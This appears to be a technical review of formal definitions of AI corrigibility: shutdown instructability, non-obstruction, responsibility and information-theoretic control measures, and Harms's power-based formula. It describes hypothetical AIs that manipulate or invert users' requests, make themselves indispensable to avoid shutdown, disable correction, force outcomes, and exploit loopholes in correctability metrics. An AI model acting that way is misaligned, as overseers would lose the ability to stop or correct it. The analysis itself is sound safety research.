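| Good for her | Stop | Carries on | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bad for her | Carry on | Stops | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| *Average* | | | *1/2* | *−1* | *0* |

The bot now gives her −1 on average, while a shutdown would give her 0, because a bot that always stops obeys her half the time. An honest, obedient bot would score +1 in both rows. Carey and Everitt report the same two averages. Their printed formula for her new utility doesn't produce these numbers by itself, but scoring +1 for obedience and −1 for disobedience does.

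She is still vigilant after the change, because she asks for a shutdown in the top row, the only row where one would help her. The bot ignores the request.

A cleverer bot could notice that she had changed and start obeying if the change showed up in something it observed, such as an earlier conversation. But this bot learns only the request from her, and the request is the same before and after. Any AI that acts on its own estimate of somebody's values has the same weakness if those values change without affecting its evidence. An obedient AI doesn't need to detect the change, because it is up to the human to act on it.

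### Which AIs remain under control?

In Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, a change of mind consists of two interventions on the causal model. One, $g^U$, replaces the human's utility function. The other, $g^H$, replaces the rule by which the human decides what to request, since people who want different things usually behave differently. The AI's policy stays the same. It is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, in the model that results from each of them,

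$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

Carey and Everitt call this *weakly* outperforming shutdown, meaning that a tie is enough. An AI that shuts down immediately in every case is obedient, and its user counts as vigilant because she never does worse than under a shutdown. But this AI only ties with shutdown, so if the inequality were strict, it would count as obstructive and the theorem below would be false. Carey's thesis, which reprints the result, also uses "at least".

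No AI could pass for every possible change, because if the new $g^H$ describes somebody who has stopped paying attention, even a perfectly obedient system may carry on when it shouldn't. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that the human remains vigilant in all background circumstances where they were vigilant before.

Their Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion, in a comment on Turner's proposal, that being correctable might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

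An obedient policy that ensures vigilance is also non-obstructive. If the human changes in a way that preserves vigilance, the AI remains obedient. The human's utility comes after the shutdown in the causal order, so new values can't affect whether the system stops. Obedience also concerns requests set by intervention, which override whatever new rule the human follows. Vigilance and obedience are enough to show that the human does at least as well as under a shutdown, which makes the policy non-obstructive.

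**From non-obstruction to obedience and vigilance.** For this direction, Carey and Everitt show that any policy that lacks one of the two properties is obstructive under some change. There are two cases:

1. *The policy doesn't ensure vigilance.* There is then some chance that the human fails to ask for a shutdown they need and the system carries on. Give the human new values that add a huge penalty whenever the system carries on in a situation where shutdown would have been better. Their requests stay the same, and so does the set of circumstances in which they are vigilant. The penalty never applies to a shutdown. If it is large enough, the human does worse than under a shutdown.
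2. *The policy is disobedient.* There is then some situation in which the system might ignore a stop request, even if this human would never have made one there. Change the human so that they do ask in that situation, and give them a huge penalty for being ignored. They are vigilant in that situation because they ask, and nothing changes elsewhere. Again, a large enough penalty makes them worse off than a shutdown would.

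The second case explains what is wrong with the chatbot that has no stop function and is weakly shutdown instructable only because its users never want to stop. Say that each of them gains 1 from talking and 0 from a shutdown. Now let one user in a hundred change her mind and ask it to stop, and suppose that being ignored costs her 1,000. The average falls to

$$0.99(1) + 0.01(-1000) = -9.01,$$

while a shutdown would have given 0. The bot was obstructive all along.

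If she lost only 50 by being ignored, the average would be 0.49 and the bot would pass. The theorem requires perfect obedience because it allows losses of any size. Carey and Everitt use it to justify their strict definition, since any lapse, however rare, leaves some possible world in which the human suffers from lacking control. That is correct, but some of those worlds involve very strange values. Turner's version lets the analyst leave out strange goals, and for a short enough list of mild goals, an AI that sometimes disobeys may be good enough. But people want an off switch largely for situations they didn't foresee, which a short list may not cover.

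### Why caution is missing

Theorem 14 doesn't include caution because both sides of Carey and Everitt's inequality include everything the AI did before the request. The firm with the unreadable accounts gets −4 if it keeps its AI and −5 if it shuts it down, so the AI satisfies the inequality. It would also do so under any new values that still made keeping it the less bad option. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that non-obstruction lets an AI avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

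Turner's original comparison is stricter here because its baseline is never having turned the AI on. If the firm would have been at 0 without the AI, −4 is a loss and the AI is obstructive. A trading program that loses a fortune in its first second and obeys every request from then on also fails Turner's test, but it passes Carey and Everitt's because a shutdown after the first second wouldn't bring the money back. In their framework, only caution could rule it out.

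Their baseline has two advantages. The goal that nobody ever turns on an AI is no longer a problem, because it is equally unmet whether the running system stops or carries on. A tester can also estimate what a shutdown would do by shutting a system down, but can no longer observe what would have happened if nobody had turned it on. With this baseline, however, Theorem 14 concerns control over what the AI does next, so it can hold for a human whose options the AI has already ruined.

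The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance also excludes many ordinary changes of mind. Somebody who always gains from talking to a chatbot counts as vigilant even if she has never thought about stopping, because she has never needed to. Suppose she starts a new job and the late-night conversations now keep her from getting enough sleep, but she carries on out of habit. She is no longer vigilant, because her values have changed and her behaviour hasn't. Even if the bot is honest and ready to stop, she ends up worse off than if it had been shut down. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only people who still ask the bot to stop when they need to.

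Even with these gaps, the result favours obeying the human over guessing well what the human wants. Carey and Everitt point out that some other restriction on changes of mind might make every shutdown aligned policy non-obstructive. But shutdown instructable policies would be non-obstructive under that restriction too, because they are all shutdown aligned. They are also non-obstructive when changes of mind preserve vigilance, while the manipulate-invert policy is not.

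### When uncertainty forces an AI to listen

The manipulate-invert bot can do without honest requests only because it knows exactly how it has distorted them. Suppose instead that the manipulation works on nine users in ten, and that the bot can't tell which ones. Consider a user for whom talking is bad. Nine times in ten she asks to carry on, and the bot does the opposite and stops. One time in ten she asks it to stop, and the bot carries on, which costs her 1. She can therefore expect

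$$0.9(0) + 0.1(-1) = -0.1.$$

A shutdown would give her a utility of 0, so the bot is no longer shutdown aligned. It still benefits users on average, with an expected utility of 0.4, because most users who gain from talking can continue. But shutdown alignment requires the system to stop with certainty when continuing is worse, and the bot no longer does this for some users.

Inverting the requests less often wouldn't help. After the manipulation, either request might come from a user who is harmed by talking, so the bot can never safely carry on. It could stay shutdown aligned by always stopping, but then it would be useless. To ever carry on safely, it has to leave the user's judgement alone and stop when she asks.

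Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 generalises this. A shutdown aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable if four conditions hold:

- The AI doesn't shut down in every case.
- Its decision settles whether the system shuts down, so $D_2 = S$.
- It is uncertain about the human's values. If the human asks for shutdown, or isn't vigilant, then the AI's observations always leave some chance that shutdown is the better option.
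- It is cautious.

The argument depends mainly on the condition on uncertainty. If the human asks for shutdown and the AI can't rule out that they are right, then by continuing it might be acting when it should have stopped. A shutdown aligned policy can't take that risk, however small. If the AI has made the human's requests unreliable, it has the same doubt whatever they ask for, so it has to stop every time, which the first condition excludes. Caution is on the list only because weak shutdown instructability includes it.

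The formal uncertainty condition compares the human's expected utility with the shutdown utility, but does not specify which policy to use when calculating the expected utility. If it is the AI's own policy, then shutdown is never strictly better with a shutdown aligned AI, because whenever that AI stops, the human gets exactly the shutdown utility. The condition could then hold only if nobody ever asked for a shutdown, and we would learn almost nothing from the theorem. The theorem is informative if the condition instead compares stopping with carrying on, as in the chatbot example.

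Even on that reading, Theorem 10 guarantees only the weak form of obedience, so the human could still lose control after a change of mind, as in the example of the chatbot without a stop function.

The theorem also relies on uncertainty that an AI may lose as it learns more about its user. Its probabilities describe the actual situation, not the AI's beliefs about it. An AI that was wrongly sure of its user's values could override her, but it would then fail to be shutdown aligned. If it was sure and correct, it could override her and remain shutdown aligned until she changed her mind in a way it could not detect.

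## How can one measure whether a human's choice changes what happens?

Shutdown instructability and non-obstruction are each either satisfied or not, and checking them requires knowing what is good for the human. A more modest test is whether the human's choice changes what happens. The result can be a matter of degree, and the test doesn't require a utility function. It should also detect an AI that brings about the same result whatever its user says.

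The simplest version is the but-for test. An outcome depended on somebody's choice if it would have been different but for that choice.

### When several causes would each have been enough

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In an example from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won if any one voter had switched sides, so no vote counts as a cause of the victory under the test. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw doesn't count as a cause either.

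Their repair is to let other facts change first. Roughly, one event causes another if some change to the rest of the situation would make the second depend on the first. A further condition rules out Billy, whose rock never hit anything. If $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed, the **degree of responsibility** is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before one person's vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 election it is 1/501, and in a 6–5 election each of the six winning voters gets 1. Suzy gets 1/2 because one change, Billy not throwing, makes the result depend on her. Billy gets 0.

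Chockler and Halpern's model fits people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment with a triangle-counting game in which the model was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people shared out responsibility.

Responsibility for a result is different from control over it. Suppose a trading program is going to stop at noon whatever happens, and at noon its owner also orders it to stop. Either cause would have been enough, so the owner's degree of responsibility is 1/2, even though he could not have kept the program running. One half is a sensible figure for sharing out credit or blame. The plain but-for test is better for finding out whether the owner controls the program, because it shows that his order made no difference.

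Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations they thought possible. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies a related idea to teams of people and machines, rating how blameworthy an action was compared with a particular alternative, given what each party could know.

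In their 2018 work on meaningful human control of autonomous systems, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a condition similar to the but-for test. A system must respond to human reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if people had had reason to want something else. This condition covers cases in which nobody gives an order, but it doesn't measure how much control people have. On its own it may also be too permissive, since the manipulate-invert chatbot responds perfectly to what is good for its user while disobeying everything she asks.

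Degrees of responsibility provide a scale only for one known set of actions and one known outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018) point out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that a system's designer needs to know how much a human will contribute on average, over many future events that nobody can predict exactly. They and several other researchers use information theory to measure this average contribution.

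### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. In general, the uncertainty of a variable $Y$, called its entropy, is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

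Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known.

Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to go to one of four rooms, two upstairs and two downstairs, and is equally likely to choose any of them.

| What the robot does | Uncertainty about where it goes | Uncertainty left once the instruction is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the room named | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
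| Goes to the right floor, but always to the same room there | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always goes to the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to a random room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The four instructions lead to four outcomes in the first row, two in the second and one in the third. In the last row the robot's destination varies just as much as in the first, but the owner has no influence on it.

Mutual information depends on how often people use each option. If the owner says "kitchen" 97% of the time and names each of the other rooms 1% of the time, the obedient robot in the first row scores only 0.24 bits, although it would still go anywhere she sent it. An off switch that people rarely need would have a low score for the same reason. **Channel capacity** avoids this problem by taking the highest mutual information that any pattern of instructions could produce:

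$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The obedient robot's capacity is 2 bits, however seldom its owner uses the other three rooms.

A record of past behaviour can also make a user's influence look greater than it is. Suppose a chatbot decides by coin toss whether to stop, then talks the user into asking for whatever it has decided. Requests and results match every time, so the record shows one bit of mutual information, even though the user's request has no effect on the result. The correlation disappears if a tester sets the request by intervention, as Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires. A measure of control therefore has to use the results of interventions.

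An AI that always shuts down as soon as it starts satisfies shutdown instructability. But it shuts down whether its user asks it to stop or to carry on, so by this measure of capacity, the user has 0 bits of influence over whether it runs.

### How many policies could the human install?

Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, used channel capacity to measure how far people can change an AI. He started with a small world of three places, A, B and C. An agent begins at B and has ten time steps. It can move left, move right, do nothing or disable its own correction. If it disables correction immediately, it moves freely among the three places until the end. If it does anything else, it receives a new policy that takes it to A, and its own choices no longer matter.

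In this world it is easy to say whether the agent accepts correction: it does unless it chooses to disable it. But an agent that people can send only to A is less correctable than one they could also send to B. To capture the difference, Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, defined the correctability of an AI's current policy, in state $s_t$ and by a later time $n$, as

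$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\left(\pi^H_t;\ \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t,\ \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

Here $\pi^H_t$ is the human's policy now and $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the AI's policy later. The set $\Pi^{\text{human}}$ contains the policies the human could think of and follow, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing among them. Turner modelled the definition on empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into later states.

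If the human can reliably install any one of $k$ different policies, the measure equals $\log_2 k$. In the three-place world this gives:

- 0 bits if the agent disables correction;
- 0 bits if it accepts correction but always receives the policy that leads to A, because the human then has nothing to choose;
- 1 bit if the human can choose between policies that lead to A and B;
- about 1.58 bits if she can choose among all three places.

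The measure applies to policies rather than individual actions. A robot with a fixed rule to jump left whenever its owner jumps left would score close to zero, because the rule never changes. So would a chatbot with the fixed policy "stop when asked", unless one counts the shutdown itself as a change of policy. The measure therefore describes people's power to reprogram an AI better than their power to stop it.

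### Painting a wall

Turner's main example adds a human whom the AI can influence. The two players decide whether a room should be red or blue. The human can make an ordinary attempt to paint it, paint it with determination, or use a terminal to give the AI any new policy. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal off or on, or try to get the colour it wants in one of three ways:

- *Persuasion* defeats an ordinary attempt by the human, but not a determined one.
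- *Manipulation* comes in strengths from just above 0% to just below 100%. At a strength of 30%, the AI has a 30% chance of getting its colour whatever the human does, including any attempt to change its policy.
- *Force* always works, and also overrides any correction.

An AI that immediately disables the terminal, or forces a colour every time, gets the lowest possible score. Manipulation lowers the score in proportion to how well it works. Suppose the human wants to install one of two new policies, and the AI manipulates her at a strength of 30%. Her choice takes effect 70% of the time, so the measure is 0.7 bits by the next turn. If she tries again and the AI keeps manipulating her, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the measure rises to 0.91 bits. An AI that delays correction can therefore look quite correctable if the later time $n$ is far enough away.

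Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the human can always ignore it. Turner explains that manipulation overrides a person's policy whatever she wants, while honest persuasion gives her true, unfiltered information whose effect depends on her goals. After honest advice, someone who likes red shoes buys red ones and someone who likes blue shoes buys blue ones. If everyone buys red shoes regardless of what they like, something has manipulated them. Manipulation in this sense also obstructs people, since it makes many of the goals they might have harder to achieve.

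In the wall-painting game, however, Turner wrote the difference between the two into the rules. One reader objected that this requires defining manipulation first, and that outside a toy example an AI could use any trick the definition missed. Turner replied that he had skipped these problems because he was proposing a measurement, not a solution.

### Why a reward maximiser would score badly

Turner notes that almost any reward based on the state of the room leads the AI to force one colour or the other. He had already explained why using the three-place world. Suppose the agent gets a reward only for where it is after the last step, and chooses whatever brings the highest reward. If it disables correction, it can reach any of the three places, and if it accepts correction, it ends up at A. Accepting is therefore as good as disabling only when A has the highest reward. If each place gets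 a different reward at random, this happens one time in three, or one time in a hundred if there are a hundred places.

Even when A is best, the agent has no reason to prefer correction, since it could disable the correction and walk to A by itself. And people want to be able to send an agent to more than one place. Writing $R$ for the reward, the agent is willing to be sent to each of the three only if

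$$R(A) \geq R(B), R(C), \quad R(B) \geq R(A), R(C), \quad R(C) \geq R(A), R(B).$$

These can all be true only if the three rewards are equal, but then the agent has no reason to go anywhere in particular.

One possible fix is to reward the agent more for ending up corrected than uncorrected. It then accepts any of the three corrections. But if the world were slightly different, so that the human would normally leave the agent alone, the same reward would give it a reason to manipulate her into correcting it. Turner says it is incoherent to demand an agent that gladly accepts many different corrections, judged by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility.

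In the comment thread *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, Turner wrote that he had shown the result only for this one environment. A commenter also objected that the proof fails if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history, including its actions. Another comment gives the example of a reward that penalises the agent for disabling correction. Its writer calls this "hacky" because it just bans the one bad action, and manipulating the human can still be as good for the agent as leaving her alone.

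Turner later became more sceptical of the result, writing in 2023 that its technical claims were correct but had no practical bearing on AI alignment. In reinforcement learning, the reward adjusts a network during training, and the trained system need not have the reward as its goal or pursue any goal perfectly. The argument therefore applies to an idealised agent that maximises a reward for final states, and is little guide to how often real systems will resist correction.

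### High scores without control

An AI can score well on Turner's measure without doing what the person correcting it intends, because the measure only captures whether her choice changes the result. If the AI always installs the opposite of the policy she specifies, each of her choices still leads to a different result, so the mutual information is as high as if it had obeyed. Similarly, an off switch with its labels swapped still carries a full bit. A person who discovers the swap can use the switch correctly, but one who doesn't will get the wrong result every time.

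Irrelevant changes also raise the score. Suppose an AI lets its user choose between two responses in each of twenty situations that will never arise. The user can install any of $2^{20}$ policies, so the AI scores 20 bits even though it has no off switch. An AI whose user can choose only between its current policy and a policy of staying switched off scores 1 bit, although most people would prefer the second AI.

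A reader raised a related objection, that the measure can score an AI higher for offering bad policies than for offering good ones. If there are $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones, an AI that offers a free choice among the bad ones scores about 166 bits, while one that offers only the good ones scores about 100. The reader suggested giving more weight to changes that people might want. That would help, but it would make the measure depend on the human's values, which the original version does not.

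The measure also doesn't count harm the human suffers in making a correction. In Turner's most extreme case, the AI kills her just before it changes its policy exactly as she asked. The score is still high because her choice determined the new policy.

The pseudonymous reader tailcalled added in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* that an AI could lock the human in a box with a computer that gives her complete control over the AI's policy once she enters a password. Because the measure takes a maximum over everything she could do, it counts the influence she would have after entering the password, however unlikely she is to find it. The AI could even allow corrections only if she behaved in ways no human ever would.

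An AI built to maximise the measure would have reason to exploit these loopholes. tailcalled argues that it would begin by offering changes to irrelevant parts of its policy, since an important change might stop it from raising its score later. Turner agrees that a high score isn't enough for the kind of correctability people want. He also thinks the measure would be hard to apply and is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

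A low score is more informative than a high one. If nothing the human can do would change the AI's later policy, she can't reprogram it.

### The human's share in automated systems

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, ask a more practical question about people who already work with automation: how much of the result comes from the human? Their answer is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the automation doesn't account for. If $Z$ is the action finally taken, and $Y$ is everything the automated system has measured, inferred and recommended, then

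$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

The share is 0 if knowing what the automation did is enough to predict the outcome, and 1 if it is no help at all. Suppose a factory's system recommends accepting half of all items and rejecting the other half, and an inspector has the final say. If she follows every recommendation, her share is 0. If she departs from one in ten, at random, it is already 47%, because

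$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and $H(Z) = 1$.

Under this measure, whatever the automation leaves unexplained counts as the human's contribution, so an inspector who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 100%. An inspector who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0%, although she reverses every decision. The measure also covers only what people actually contribute, not what they could do. A supervisor who carefully checks a reliable machine and never needs to overrule it scores 0%, as does one whose override button is broken. Distinguishing these two cases would require pressing the button to see whether it works.

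Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that identifies possible targets but leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the system is and has the same priorities as its designers. They measured the ability to tell targets from other objects by $d'$, the distance between the average signal from targets and the average signal from other objects, in standard deviations. When the system's $d'$ is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. The share is this low even though the operator makes every final decision, because a rational person with much worse information than the machine nearly always follows it.

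The human's share can partly recover when the operator and the system have different priorities. With a system three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the two set very different thresholds for firing. The operator then has good reason to distrust the system's advice, because it reflects a different judgment about which mistakes are acceptable.

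In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two experiments. Students played factory inspectors who used the length of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified the item. Forty per cent of the items were defective. Each student judged 100 items with each of two systems, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

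The first experiment had 60 students. For half of them the rectangles were hard to tell apart ($d' = 1$), and for the other half they were easier ($d' = 2.3$). Every student used both a weak system ($d' = 1$) and an accurate one ($d' = 2.3$). The second experiment gave 30 more students the hard rectangles and two accurate systems. One used the threshold that the students should have used. The other's threshold was set to avoid missing defects, so it also flagged 65% of the good items.

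| Experiment | Student's $d'$ | System's $d'$ | System's threshold | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Same | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Same | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | Same | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Same | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Same | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Very different | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but they were not always equal. In both experiments, students with hard rectangles who used an accurate system with the right threshold contributed over three times as much as the model predicted.

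Their extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, these students and the system together reached a $d'$ of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. A larger human share can therefore reflect poor judgement, and a company that tried to maximise it might make its product less safe. The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task for small rewards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to experienced operators.

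The original measure needs many repeated decisions under stable conditions. For a single accident, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One compares the human's final beliefs with what she would have believed from the system's information alone, and from her own information alone. The closer her final beliefs are to those based on the system alone, the smaller her contribution. The other measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

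$$\frac{e^{U(\text{action taken})}}{e^{U(\text{best action})}}.$$

The best available action scores 1, and an action whose expected utility is one unit lower scores about 0.37. The score depends on the scale used for utility, so an investigator has to justify that scale before using the score to blame anyone.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses a similar ratio for text that people write with an AI model. It divides the mutual information between the human's input and the output by the total information in the output. If the output contains 100 bits and the input accounts for 30 of them, the human contributed 30%.

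*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer) extends Douer and Meyer's approach to decisions whose circumstances change over time. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 participants, which found that people contributed less when they only supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation gave them advice. An earlier analysis by Douer and Meyer had treated approving each action and being able to veto it as equivalent, because the human receives the same information in both cases. The newer result suggests that a supervisor with a working veto may have less influence in practice than that analysis implies.

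## Can correctability be defined as the power of the person in charge?

Turner's measure gives an off switch with swapped labels a full bit, even though an unsuspecting user gets the opposite of what she wants. Control could instead mean power, meaning how well people's actions get them what they value. Max Harms, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases a plan for safer AI on this idea in *0. CAST* (2024). Under the plan, called "Corrigibility as Singular Target" (CAST), an AI's only goal would be to empower its principal to correct it.

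Harms thinks Soares and colleagues made a mistake in 2015 by treating willingness to shut down as a separate problem. In his view, obedience, transparency, caution and acceptance of shutdown all come from one simple property. He compares assembling a corrigible agent from these parts to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together.

He also tried to write the property as a formula. In November 2025 he reported that an AI maximising the formula would have reason to ruin the world. He now recommends discarding the formula but still defends the goal.

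### Getting what you want by acting on it

Harms's model has four variables. Alice's values $V$ influence her action $A$, and her action influences some part of the world $D$, such as what she eats. Her values can also affect $D$ without any deliberate action, for example if her body language reveals her wishes. The environment $X$, which includes the AI, can influence the other three variables.

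At first, Harms compared what Alice gets by acting with what she gets by doing nothing. This comparison fails because an AI could wait for Alice to do anything at all, read her wishes from her body language, and arrange the world to suit her. She would appear powerful even though her choice of action made no difference.

His published formula isolates the action:

$$\text{localPower}(x,v)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{v'\sim Q,\; a\sim P(A\mid x,v)\\ d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}}[v(d)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\substack{v'\sim Q,\; a'\sim P(A\mid x,v')\\ d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}}[v(d')]$$

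Here $v$ represents Alice's values as a function that gives each outcome a number, and $v'$ is another set of values drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. In both terms, the outcome is scored by $v$ and the rest of the world reacts as though Alice's values were $v'$. The terms differ only in her action, which is based on $v$ in the first and $v'$ in the second. **Power** is therefore what Alice gains by acting on her own values instead of random ones.

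In Harms's example, Alice is a queen and $D$ is her dinner. On a scale from −100 to +100, she values broccoli at −50, cake at +10 and pizza at +80. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability

$$0.9(0.7) + 0.05(0.15) + 0.05(0.15) = 0.645,$$

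and each of the other foods with probability 0.1775. On average, her dinner is worth

$$0.645(80) + 0.1775(10) + 0.1775(-50) = 44.5.$$

This is the first term. In the second, Alice orders according to random values that are equally likely to favour any of the three foods, so each food arrives a third of the time. By her real values, the average dinner is then worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her power is the first term minus the second, about 31.

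Harms then changes the servants. The last row of this table is an addition to his example:

| What the servants do | She orders by her own values | She orders by random values | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often bring the wrong food | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Bring broccoli when she orders pizza, and the reverse | −40.5 | 13.3 | −53.8 |

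The servants who read her wishes bring her pizza every night, which is worth 80, more than she gets in any other household. The formula still gives her no power because her order has no effect. If she ordered pizza while her body language showed somebody else's wishes, these servants would bring that other person's favourite. The last row shows the difference from Turner's measure, which would score the servants who swap the orders as high as the obedient ones.

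One reader asked Harms why an AI wouldn't manipulate what Alice asks for and leave her values alone. For example, if pizza is the easiest food to provide, the AI could make everyone order pizza. Harms replied that Alice would then take the same action whatever she valued, so the two terms would be equal and her power would be zero.

This answer covers an AI that makes people's requests uniform, but not one that scrambles them and then unscrambles them. With Carey and Everitt's manipulate-invert chatbot, for example, the user's values still determine her request, which in turn determines the outcome. If the two possible sets of values in their example are equally likely, the user's power is 1/2 with both this bot and the honest, obedient one. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition distinguishes the two bots because it sets the request by intervention, whereas Harms's formula uses whatever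 requests the manipulated user would make.

### From power to corrigibility

Harms fixes the distribution $Q$ in advance instead of basing it on what Alice is likely to value, because otherwise an AI could raise her power by changing her values. If $Q$ followed her actual values and the AI made them completely predictable, $v'$ would always equal $v$ and her power would be exactly zero, which would be an increase if it had been negative. If her power was positive, the AI could usually raise it by making her values more random. There are infinitely many possible sets of values, so Harms can't weight them all equally and gives more weight to simpler ones.

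He then averages over $Q$ to get the power that an environment gives its principal, whatever she happens to value:

$$\text{power}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\text{localPower}(x,v)]$$

In the dinner example, where $Q$ picks a whole number from −100 to 100 for each food, the careless servants give a power of about 23 and the obedient ones about 43.

**Empowerment** is the rise in power that the AI's policy $\pi$ causes, compared with the null policy $\pi_0$, under which the AI does nothing:

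$$\text{empowerment}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X\mid\pi)}[\text{power}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X\mid\pi_0)}[\text{power}(x)]$$

An AI that trained the careless servants to be obedient would score about 19, as long as they would have stayed careless without it. Harms's measure depends on how much better the results are by the person's own values, unlike empowerment, on which Turner modelled his measure.

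Empowerment alone gives an AI no reason to leave its principal's values as they are. If it could increase her power by reshaping what she wants, it would. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a measure of how similar her values are to what they would have been under the null policy:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

The similarity is 1 if the two distributions of values are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping. It uses $P$, the actual probabilities, to protect the values she is really likely to have.

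He defines manipulation using the same two quantities:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi)=\frac{1+\max(0,-\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)}-1$$

An AI that takes no power from the person in charge and leaves her values alone scores 0. One that takes away 19 units of power scores 19, or 39 if it also changes her values enough to lower the similarity to 0.5.

Harms multiplies the two parts of the corrigibility formula because he sees no obvious exchange rate between them, such as how much change in values 15 units of power would be worth. But multiplying them also sets an exchange rate. An AI that adds 20 units of power and leaves its principal's values unchanged, for a similarity of 1, scores 20. One that adds 50 units but lowers the similarity to 0.5 scores 25, so a large enough gain in power can still outweigh brainwashing the principal.

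Harms tried the formula on a version of the shutdown problem. Even if the AI is nearly certain that its principal wants it to shut down, it doesn't do so before she acts, because her power is an average over everything she might have valued, and an AI that has switched itself off can't respond to any other request. It uses its first move to protect her values and help her express them, then shuts down when she says so. An AI that switches itself off immediately can satisfy shutdown instructability, but under this formula it does no better than the null policy, which scores 0.

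Harms points out that the result is incomplete. The AI in the original problem is supposed to do useful work until somebody stops it, but this one only prepares for a command. The model needs several steps to give the AI both a job and a later order to stop.

### Teaching, protection and time

Harms called the formula "assuredly wrong" when he published it, mainly because of the similarity term. Discussing the history of philosophy with someone can change her values, and the formula penalises an AI for doing so even if she is glad of the change. It might even give the AI a reason to brainwash her into forgetting what she had learned. Harms knew of no better way to distinguish unwelcome changes in values from ordinary growth, a problem that any definition of manipulation faces.

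A reader pointed out that the term also stops an AI from protecting its principal. If propagandists would have changed her values had the AI done nothing, shielding her from them moves her values away from the baseline. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI couldn't even let her use a fortress it had built for her defence, and in the extreme case it might manipulate her on behalf of the outsiders who would otherwise have done so.

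The same reader had long doubted that corrigibility would make it unnecessary to understand human values, and thought Harms's work confirmed this doubt. Harms conceded that an AI following his formula has to learn at least roughly what its principal values so that it can avoid disturbing those things. He still considers it an advantage that the AI's designers would not have to supply a theory of human values beforehand.

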